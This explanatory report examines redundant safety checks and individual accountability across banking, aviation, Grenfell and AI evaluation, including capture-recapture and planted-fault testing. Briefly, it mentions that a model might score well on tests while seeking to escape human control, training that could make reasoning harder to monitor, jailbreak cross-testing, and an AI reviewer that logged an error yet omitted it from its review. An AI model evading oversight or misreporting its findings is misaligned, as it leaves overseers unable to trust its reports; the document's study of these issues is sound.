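Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report was less definite. It gave a central estimate of just under two, but added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was accurate, but it would have misled a regulator who relied on it, because it left out how close the estimate was to two and how uncertain it was.

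An outsider can sometimes reveal a problem just by asking questions. During an earlier review, METR's follow-up questions helped Anthropic notice that its staff had misunderstood one another about how its training methods might make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. The organisations involved in Milstar also each held part of the information, but no outsider asked them all the same question.

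Developers can also check each other, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025 when they tested each other's models. VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* quotes Anthropic's argument that there are too many possible test scenarios for any one team to explore. This is a stronger argument for having several evaluators who design their own tests than for having several who run the same ones.

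That distinction may limit how much the current expansion can achieve. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has named four areas it wants outsiders to examine and seven principles it wants them to follow, including allowing time to fix problems before publication. But OpenAI can't list risks it hasn't noticed. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own view in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), thinks that people talk about "verifying" and "auditing" as if the science were further along than it is. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and good scores may only mean that the model learned in training to do well on the tests. If so, a developer, an evaluator and a regulator could each run those tests diligently and all miss the same danger.

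## Does making one person accountable solve the problem?

No public body had a clear duty to investigate the Hugging Face breach. A common remedy for such gaps is to make one person answerable for the outcome, however many others contribute to it. Her job is to make sure somebody checks the engine or the loan, and to explain why if nobody did. She isn't another checker, and may never look at either herself. The Milstar accident board looked for such a person, a "process owner", and didn't find one.

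### The bankers' two excuses

Before the financial crisis of 2008, British banks had plenty of people checking risks, and many used a system called the "three lines of defence". Traders and lenders are supposed to manage the risks they take, risk and compliance staff set limits and monitor them, and internal auditors check the work of both.

The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, in *Changing banking for good* (2013), concluded that this system appeared to have created "a wholly misplaced sense of security". It found that "responsibilities have been blurred, accountability diluted", and that much of the checking had become box-ticking.

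Senior bankers offered two excuses for what had gone wrong. Some claimed not to have known. In a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Banking* (2013), a member of the Commission called this the "Macavity defence", after T. S. Eliot's cat, who is never at the scene of the crime. Others said everyone had taken part in the decision, so nobody could be singled out. The Commission called this the "Murder on the Orient Express defence", after Agatha Christie's novel.

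The Commission thought some of the ignorance was deliberate. Executives knew that regulators would not punish them for what they could not see, and "promptly donned the blindfolds". At Milstar, by contrast, people had honestly misunderstood one another's work. An executive who prefers not to know will not welcome a colleague pointing out the gap, so the Commission wanted to give executives a reason to find out. The Bank of England's *BoE response to Final Report of Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards* quotes the Commission's principle that "responsibility that is too thinly diffused can be too readily disowned".

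Besides blurred responsibility, the Commission found that risk, compliance and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the people making money. A risk officer who does her job but is ignored needs more power, and making someone else accountable may not give her any. In addition to a named owner, the Commission therefore recommended that the heads of these departments have direct access to the board and stronger protection for their independence. Industry has not abandoned the three lines model either. *Spotlight Review 3 Lines Model and Risk Register* (2023), from the financial standards body FMSB, calls it "a force for good".

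### Who was responsible for the wall at Grenfell?

The fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people on 14 June 2017. It spread quickly up the outside of the building because a recent refurbishment had added combustible cladding. In its 2024 final report, the Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that the architect, the main contractor and the cladding subcontractor had each assumed that someone else was responsible for the fire safety of the outside wall.

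Companies facing blame for 72 deaths have an obvious motive to say the job was somebody else's, but the inquiry could check their accounts against their contracts. It found that they had not properly understood their obligations or had given them little attention. This finding is therefore stronger evidence of a coverage gap than the AWACS crew's testimony.

The inquiry's chairman, Sir Martin Moore-Bick, said that the parties "all contributed to it in one way or another", mostly through incompetence but in some cases through "dishonesty and greed". Manufacturers had misled customers about how their products behaved in a fire. A single person accountable for the wall might have asked for the test results and still received misleading ones.

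### Money, liability and bricks

Aviation, banking and high-rise housing all have laws that name someone, but they differ in whom they name and what that person can do.

| | Airlines and maintenance companies in Europe | UK banks and other financial firms | High-rise homes in England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is named | An accountable manager, usually the chief executive | A senior manager for each important area | Whoever owns the common parts or must repair them, often a company |
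| What the role involves | Making sure the company can pay for the work and do it to the required standard | Taking reasonable steps to prevent breaches in that area | Assessing the risks of fire spread and structural failure, and taking all reasonable steps to control them |
| Regulator's part | Accepts the manager as part of the company's approval | Approves the manager before he or she starts | Registers the building and assesses how the owner manages its risks |
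| Main penalty | The company can lose its approval | A personal fine or ban | A fine, or up to two years in prison if a breach puts people in serious danger |

The aviation role is mainly about money and authority. European guidance does not expect an accountable manager to be a technical expert. If he isn't the chief executive, the regulator must be satisfied that he has direct access to the chief executive and enough money for maintenance. He also signs a commitment that the company will follow its own procedures. This makes it harder for a maintenance department to say that it wanted to do a check but had no budget. The role would do less to prevent a mistake like Eastern's missing seals, because the mechanics had enough O-rings.

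The UK's Senior Managers regime, which began in March 2016, depends more on personal liability. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map showing how these fit together. Under the "duty of responsibility", a regulator can act against a manager if it shows that the firm broke a rule in her area and that she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. Doyle Clayton's *How senior management in regulated finance can comply with dual regulation* explains that she may delegate work but must choose a suitable person and monitor how well that person does it. Making a reckless decision that causes a bank to fail is also a crime, with a maximum sentence of seven years in prison.

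The Commission wanted managers to have to prove that they had acted reasonably. CMS Law-Now's *Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards Final Report* (2013) objected that boards usually make key decisions together, and questioned whether it was fair to punish an individual when a regulator could not prove a breach in court. Parliament at first put the burden of proof on managers, then returned it to regulators in 2016.

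The Building Safety Act 2022 applies the idea to occupied residential buildings at least 18 metres or seven storeys high. A building can have several "accountable persons", but only one "principal accountable person", who registers the building and prepares a report on its safety. The accountable person is often a company, so each department can still believe that another is dealing with a problem. The government had also planned to require a building safety manager, but dropped this before the Act passed.

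The Act also came two years before the inquiry's final report, and followed a 2018 review by the engineer Dame Judith Hackitt that found responsibilities were unclear. The accountable person looks after an occupied building, but the firms at Grenfell made their mistakes while designing and carrying out a refurbishment. Separate duties for a principal designer and a principal contractor now cover that stage. The inquiry also recommended that a director or senior manager of the principal contractor give a personal undertaking to take all reasonable care that the finished building is safe.

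### Two penalties in thirty cases

Regulators have rarely punished senior managers. By 2020 they had opened 34 investigations involving at least one senior manager, according to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The regime then covered 811 banks, building societies and credit unions, 546 insurers and about 48,000 other firms, though most of these had only just joined.

According to FCA's *Reference Case Number*, a reply to a freedom of information request, the FCA opened 24 investigations into senior managers and closed 32 between January 2022 and late 2024. Of the 32 it closed, two ended in a fine or public censure, 28 ended in no formal action, and in the other two the FCA dropped the allegations under the regime during the investigation. The law firm HSF Kramer (2024) reports that the FCA's chair admitted it had been investigating "pretty much every case that comes in the door".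 The FCA's chief executive wanted no more than a third of cases to end without action.

Few of the cases concern whether someone made sure that others did their jobs. Of the 23 investigations still open, the FCA recorded seven as mainly about honesty, integrity and reputation, and only six as mainly about senior manager failings or systems and controls. The best-known penalty was for personal conduct. The FCA banned Jes Staley, the former head of Barclays, and fined him £1.8 million over a misleading letter about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein, though a tribunal later reduced the fine. Umesh (2026), in *FCA seeks stronger powers to raise fines on individuals*, reports that the FCA now wants to change its penalty rules after setbacks in such rulings.

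Fines for poor management have been smaller. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' soundness, fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 and a former chief executive of Wyelands Bank about £119,000. If two investigations in 30 end with fines of that size, the average across all 30 is between £5,000 and £8,000, which would hardly worry a bank executive.

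Being investigated probably worries them more. A compliance specialist quoted in City AM's *FCA under pressure to close cases into senior management* said that long investigations can damage careers without evidence of wrongdoing, and that legal costs may exceed any fine. The threat of investigation may deter managers, but it affects careful and careless ones alike, and Holmström's theory suggests that a penalty does the most good when it depends on what the person did.

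These numbers don't show that the regime failed. There would also be few penalties if it had made managers more careful.

### Did banks behave better?

When the PRA evaluated the regime in 2020, about 95 per cent of the firms it surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour. This is encouraging, but the firms were answering their own regulator. The effect on banks' conduct is hard to isolate because the regime started for all of them on the same day, while other reforms were also changing how they worked.

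Historical evidence suggests that personal liability can restrain bankers. Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran, in *For Richer, for Poorer* (2021), studied New England banks in the 1860s and 1870s, when new laws protected some of the household wealth of bankers who married after a certain date. Banks run by the protected bankers borrowed more heavily, broke lending rules more often and lost more in the depression that began in 1873. The comparison is fairly persuasive because bankers' liability depended on when they married, which was unrelated to their banks. But bankers then stood to lose family money if the bank failed, whether or not a regulator could prove anything, while modern senior managers face a small chance of a fine. The study also measured how much risk bankers took, not how carefully they supervised other people's checks.

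The government now thinks the UK regime has too much paperwork. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) sets out plans to halve the burden while keeping individual accountability. The government intends to remove from legislation the rule that firms must certify less senior staff who could do serious harm every year. Large firms said this rule produced thousands of assessments, and several respondents called the certificate a formality. Firms also had to update statements of responsibilities for minor or temporary changes. The government will repeal the detailed legal requirements for these statements and let regulators set their own.

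Most of the consultation's 58 responses came from the industry, which would save money under the changes. Respondents can reliably report how much time they spend on forms, but they can judge less reliably whether the forms prevent misconduct. Some warned that having too few senior roles could leave gaps in accountability.

Another change would remove a check on some senior managers. Regulators would no longer have to approve every appointment in advance, and for some roles the firm would vet the candidate itself and notify the regulators. The Bank of England's *Regulators unveil plans to simplify Senior Manager and Certification Regime* (2026) set out the proposals in October. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* fear that unsuitable people will get through. They may be right, but firms might vet candidates more carefully if they know no regulator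 will do so after them. Comparing appointments before and after the change could show which effect is larger.

### Scapegoats and silence

Leveson regards blame as a legal and moral idea that explains little about why accidents happen. Investigators who find someone to blame may stop before they identify the conditions that made the mistake likely. She wants safety responsibilities distributed through an organisation, so that each controller has a defined part of the work and the authority and information to do it. The organisation can still have one owner at the top, as long as it also defines everyone else's responsibilities.

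The TSB case shows how hard it can be to tell an owner from a scapegoat. In 2018 the bank moved its customers to a new computer system, and many could not use their accounts. Linklaters' *PRA takes the UK's first enforcement action* reports that regulators fined TSB £48.5 million and that the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the chief information officer, for failings in his own role. The board had approved the move, yet regulators fined no other individual. But the PRA identified something Abarca should have done, which was to get better evidence that the bank's main supplier was ready, so it did not punish him merely because his department had failed.

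Personal liability can also make people hide problems, because a manager who will have to answer for a failure has a reason to keep it quiet. On aircraft carriers, sailors speak up partly because mistaken warnings aren't punished. The UK regime requires senior managers to tell regulators anything the regulators would reasonably expect to know. In April 2026 the FCA decided to fine the chief executive of BancTrust £99,600 for breaching the conduct rules, and he has taken the case to a tribunal. Stephenson Harwood's *FCA Decision Notice in the case of Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor* describes it as one of a series of cases about failing to disclose information. Such penalties deter concealment only among people who expect to be found out.

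### One owner, several checkers

An owner can improve the checking without finding any faults herself. In the invented example at the start, two careless but independent checkers did slightly worse than one careful checker, who let through 10 per cent of faults. If an owner reviewed each checker's record and got both miss rates down from 35 to 25 per cent, about 6 per cent of faults would get through, which would make the second checker worth having.

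Making one person accountable works only if that person asks for evidence. TSB's supplier had assured Abarca that it was ready, but it depended on many subcontractors, and some of their assurances described what they expected to achieve, not what they had tested. Linklaters' *New SMCR fine* says that the case was largely about verifying confirmations from others. An owner who collects assurances without asking for evidence has the same weakness as the quality staff at Milstar, who confirmed that all the signatures were there.

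The accountable person also needs to be separate from the people who check her. The man the PRA fined at Wyelands Bank had at various times held some or all of the responsibilities of chief executive, finance chief and chief risk officer, according to A&O Shearman's *Former Chief Executive of bank fined for failing to take "reasonable steps"*. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, a witness on national emergencies wanted each risk to have an owner, an overseer from outside the owner's department, and independent experts to scrutinise both.

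Naming one person could also make everyone else feel less responsible. The Defense Science Board worried that this would happen with the Air Force's new nuclear office. Thouria Istephan, an architect on the Grenfell inquiry's panel, wanted everyone in construction to feel "the weight of the responsibility you have for keeping people safe". The UK's financial rules are meant to preserve this sense of responsibility by applying basic conduct rules to nearly all staff. The certification that the government plans to remove from legislation also applies to people below senior management, so if regulators replace it with something much weaker, the regime will rely more on its senior managers.

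The best evidence for naming people comes from jobs far below the chief executive's. At Meta, assigning one engineer to review a code change got it reviewed sooner, and in Berlin, people who expected feedback on their own checks kept checking. Both involved a specific task, as does signing for a nuclear weapon at each handover. After Minot, the Defense Science Board wanted to restore that practice for bombers, along with closer control by commanders. A chief executive who answers for 10,000 such tasks can't do the same for each one. She can make sure that every task is assigned to a named person, but that would not have helped in the Milstar case unless someone had first noticed that the flight tape needed testing.

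### Who answers for an AI model?

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks companies that sign its safety chapter to divide responsibility for "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. A board committee or independent body oversees how the company manages the risk. Responsibility for managing it belongs to the executives who run the activities that create it, such as the head of research. At least one other executive who doesn't run those activities, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them, and internal or external auditors check that the risk is managed adequately.

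This is close to the three lines of defence that the Parliamentary Commission criticised, with board oversight added. The Code avoids some of the old faults by requiring companies to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. However, several executives can share ownership of a risk, so a company can comply without naming one person who answers for a model. Fines under the AI Act's rules for these models also fall on the company. An executive could therefore still use the Orient Express defence, at least with the regulator.

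Few AI laws in force assign responsibility to a particular officer. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe their internal governance but doesn't make a particular executive liable for it. Developers outside the EU must appoint a representative there, who keeps documents and deals with the AI Office but does not run the company's safety work. US federal agencies have had to appoint chief AI officers since 2024, and those officers both promote the use of AI and manage its risks. The EU Code tries to avoid that combination by having someone else monitor the risk owners.

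UK finance has the strongest personal duties, although nobody designed them for AI. The regulators have not created a dedicated AI role, so each senior manager answers for the AI used in her own area. The lawyer David Rundle (2026), in *AI exposes senior management accountability gap*, complains that the FCA's recent findings on good practice do little to clarify what the regulator expects of senior managers. The TSB case gives some indication, because a manager who buys a model and accepts the developer's word that it is safe may be in much the same position as Abarca. But she will find it harder to get better evidence, since even specialist evaluators depend on what the developer lets them see.

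## How can one tell whether another check adds safety?

An executive responsible for thousands of checks can still find out whether a particular one is worth having by comparing the faults the whole process catches with those one person would have caught alone. Counting only the faults the check itself catches isn't enough, because people earlier in the process may be catching fewer than they would without it.

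### Start with who checks what

Before measuring anything, a team should list every task that keeps the process safe, who does it, and what data or equipment that person uses. Someone should then ask each person separately what they check, what they assume others have already checked, and what they expect others to catch later. Their answers should reveal any gaps. Listing the data matters because several groups tested Milstar's software without the number used in flight.

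People sometimes notice that a safety step has been skipped and do nothing about it. The US Department of Energy's *Human Performance Improvement Handbook* (2009) gives an example from the pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, where a leak of toxic gas killed thousands of people in December 1984. Workers were flushing pipes with water, and the procedure required a metal disc to keep the water out of a tank of a highly reactive chemical. The maintenance supervisor who normally directed the job was on another assignment. An operator later testified that he had noticed the disc was missing but that "it was not my job to do anything about it". The list should therefore also name someone accountable for each task, who must act when somebody reports a skipped step.

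### Three catch rates

The team then needs three figures: the share of faults the first checker catches when she knows nobody else will look, the share she catches when she knows a colleague will, and the share the two catch between them. It can measure all three by planting known faults and counting how many each person finds.

The colleague's check improves safety only if the two checkers together catch a larger share of errors than the first checker catches alone. Comparing the first checker's catch rate with and without the colleague helps to explain a disappointing result, as these invented figures show.

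| First checker alone | First checker with a colleague | Both together | Likely explanation | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 97% | The colleague catches most of what she misses | Keep the check if it is worth the cost |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | The colleague misses the same faults | Give the colleague a different task or method |
| 90% | 75% | 90% | She relies on the colleague, which cancels the benefit | Give each person individual feedback |
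| 90% | 70% | 82% | She relies on the colleague too much | Give individual feedback, or drop the check |

To compare the two arrangements fairly on similar work, the team could choose at random which items get one checker and which get two, and tell the checkers which is which. It could use copies of old work that has already passed every check, so that nothing is released after only one person has seen it. But people who know they are doing an exercise may try harder, as Bunn warned about guards in mock attacks.

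The team also needs roughly 200 planted faults in each arrangement to have an 80 per cent chance of telling a solo rate of 90 per cent from a combined rate of 80 or 97. A small team might take months to get through that many.

Even a check that catches more faults may cost more than it saves. Suppose one item in 50 contains a fault, a missed fault costs £5,000, and a second check raises the share of faults caught by 4 percentage points. The check then saves an average of £4 an item (0.02 × 0.04 × £5,000). If it takes ten minutes of a colleague's time at £30 an hour, it costs £5, so it is not worth having unless it also saves the first checker some time. The answer would be different if a missed fault could kill someone, or if the delay were dangerous.

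### Two reviewers and 40 faults

Two reviewers' own results can give a rough idea of how much they both missed. Suppose Ana and Ben review the same document without seeing each other's notes. Ana finds 30 faults, Ben finds 24, and 18 are on both lists, so together they have found 36 different faults. Ben found 18 of Ana's 30, or 60 per cent. If he is just as good at finding the faults she missed, his 24 are 60 per cent of all the faults in the document, which makes the total

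30 × 24 / 18 = 40

By this estimate the pair found 90 per cent of the faults and missed four.

The method is called capture-recapture. Biologists use it to estimate animal populations by marking the animals they catch and counting how many reappear in a later catch. Researchers at Bell Labs were the first to apply it to software inspections, according to *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999).

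Ben found six of the 40 faults that Ana missed, but she might have found more than 30 herself had she been told there was no second reviewer. If she would have found 36, Ben's review added nothing, and if she would have found 38, having a second reviewer left two more faults in the document. Capture-recapture can't estimate how many she would have found alone, because it requires a second reviewer's list to compare with hers.

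An easier alternative to planting faults is to ask Ana what share of the faults she thinks she found. El Emam, Laitenberger and Harbich (1999), in *The Application of Subjective Estimates of Effectiveness to Controlling Software Inspections*, had 30 professional engineers at Bosch Telecom do this, and the median error in the fault totals calculated from their estimates was zero. Planted faults are still a better test, because individual estimates can be far off even when the median is right, and Ana may not realise that having a colleague has made her less careful.

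### Why 40 may be too low

The estimate of 40 assumes that Ana and Ben miss faults independently. Suppose the document contains another ten faults that neither of them can see, perhaps because neither understands the hardware. Their lists would not change and the estimate would still be 40, but the true total would be 50 and they would have found only 72 per cent. The estimate is also too low, though by less, whenever some faults are easier to find than others, because both reviewers tend to find the easy ones.

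*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) tested the method on documents that professionals at a NASA centre had inspected. Experimenters had put known faults into the documents, so the estimates could be compared with the true totals. The estimates were usually too low, and no version of the method was satisfactory with fewer than four inspectors.

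El-Emam and Laitenberger were more positive about using the method with two inspectors. In their simulations, a version by the statistician Chapman led to better decisions about whether to inspect again than never reinspecting. Chapman's version adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result, which gives 39.8 for Ana and Ben. These findings are compatible because an estimate that is too low can still be high enough to justify another inspection.

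Poor record-keeping can make the estimate too high. If Ana and Ben describe three of their shared faults so differently that the team counts them as separate, the overlap falls to 15 and the estimate rises to 48. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes a similar problem in biology. An error in a genetic test can make a known animal look like a new one, and this "ghost" never turns up again.

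The method can also fail without warning. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used it to estimate how many actions by AI agents were missing from every log. In the main test, the 95 per cent interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 usable runs. In a simulation, he made the logs lose a fifth more records of the actions that one of his three sources could never detect. The interval then contained the true number only 19 per cent of the time, yet it was barely wider than before. A team therefore can't tell from the estimate whether its reviewers share blind spots, and has to look at how they work and what information they use.

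Planted faults can correct the estimate. Suppose the team had added 20 faults to the document, and Ana and Ben together found 14 of them, or 70 per cent. If real faults are as hard to find as planted ones, the 36 real faults they found are 70 per cent of about 51. With only 20 planted faults, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 42 to 75. The correction fails if whoever planted the faults shares the reviewers' blind spots and never thinks of planting a hardware fault.

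### Making planted faults realistic

*Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) describes a careful way to plant faults in software. The author prepared 30 small changes to open-source projects, planting defects in 25 and leaving five correct. For each defect, the author wrote a scoring rule in advance and confirmed that it detected the defect in the changed code but not in the original. The correct changes are useful because a reviewer who objects to everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

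The share of faults a reviewer finds can also depend on how many each file contains. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), an older AI model, Llama 3.3, found 94 per cent of the planted security flaws when each C file had one, but only 46 per cent when each had nine. Planting many faults in one file could therefore make a reviewer look much worse than it is in normal use.

It also helps to keep reviewers' working notes, because they can show whether a reviewer missed an error or noticed it and didn't report it. The two problems need different remedies. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 115 scientific papers with one planted error each, and the best reviewer caught 27 per cent of the errors. In some cases it had noted the error in its log but left it out of the final review.

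A team can test a check on real past faults instead of artificial ones. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, gave AI reviewers past software changes containing bugs that people had since found and fixed. The best reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, identified in its top five comments 80 per cent of the bugs that people had caught in review, but only 64 per cent of those that people had found later. The second figure is more relevant to a team that already has human reviewers, because it covers the bugs that human review missed. AI reviewers did considerably worse on one company's private code, so Yang and colleagues advise teams to build a test from their own projects, though such a test still leaves out bugs that nobody has found.

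### What airports have learned

Airports plant faults on a much larger scale. Many use software that occasionally inserts an image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray of a passenger's bag, then tells the screener whether she caught it. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these images, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years.

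Comparing groups of screeners reliably took about 100 planted images per screener, and decisions about individuals, such as who needs retraining, took considerably more. Screeners who did well on planted images also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past them. But screeners caught a larger share of the planted images than of the real items. Planted faults may therefore be better for comparing two arrangements than for measuring how many real faults either would catch. If Ana and Ben's planted faults were too easy to find, even the corrected total of 51 would be too low.

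One reason is that screeners sometimes recognise the planted images. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) found that in about one image in six, the threat lay at an unnatural angle to everything around it. It estimated that removing this clue would raise the miss rate only from 11.7 to 12.8 per cent. Familiarity could be a bigger problem. Catch rates at the airport in Buser's study rose over the four years, and the researchers couldn't tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had seen the same images too often. The researchers suggest replacing the easiest images when the average catch rate approaches 90 per cent.

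Planting also changes the behaviour it measures. Planted images make threats less rare, which should make screeners less likely to miss real ones. A team comparing two arrangements therefore needs to plant faults at the same rate in both, and can't assume that the results will last once it stops. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores, which gives screeners a reason to learn what the planted images look like. In software teams that expect a certain number of faults per page, inspectors may game the system by no longer looking once they have found enough.

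A planted fault that everybody misses can do real harm, so someone has to keep a list of the planted faults and remove them all before release. A hospital should plant wrong doses only in simulations.

### Improving a check, or dropping it

If two people keep missing the same faults, the team can try to make their checks more independent. The US Department of Energy's *Guide to Good Practices for Independent Verification* (1993) recommends separating the work and the check by time and distance. Someone who watches an operator read the procedure, check the label and turn a valve will naturally assume it is the right valve. Someone who comes later and works through the procedure alone is more likely to notice a mistake.

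Separation isn't always possible. Connecting a wire in the wrong place might shut down critical equipment at once, so checking afterward would be too late. In such cases the guide calls for both people to identify the component independently and agree on what to do before one of them acts and the other watches.

Separating the work from the check won't stop an operator from relying on the verifier, because he still knows a check is coming. Individual feedback is more likely to reduce this reliance.

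Giving checkers different methods may add more safety than adding people. El-Emam and Laitenberger cite an experiment by Porter and colleagues in which two inspectors did significantly better than one, but four did little better than two. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 found all the SQL injection flaws that the security company Snyk's conventional scanning tool had found, but none of the flaws in several other categories. A team using only the AI model would have missed those categories entirely, though the comparison can't show which is better overall because Snyk's tool defined the list of flaws.

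Some checks should be dropped. The 1993 guide lets a supervisor exempt a component from verification if setting it wrongly wouldn't affect the system, or if an operator would know about the mistake immediately. A supervisor can also exempt a component if checking it would expose the verifier to significant radiation, but the plant should then find another method, such as reading instruments from a distance.

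A check that has found nothing for a year may still be useful. There may have been no faults to find, or people at earlier steps may have been careful because they knew the check was there. The team can plant faults to see whether the checker notices them. To find out whether the check keeps people at earlier steps careful, the team can drop it for a random sample of the work and see whether those people's catch rate changes. Everyone who relied on the check needs to know it is gone, or removing it will leave a new gap in coverage.

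The team may also be able to remove the need for a check. The US Department of Energy's 2009 handbook recommends interlocks, which physically prevent a wrong action, and changes to equipment so that people don't have to monitor it repeatedly. An interlock can fail too, so someone still has to test it, but that person no longer has to catch every mistake as it happens.
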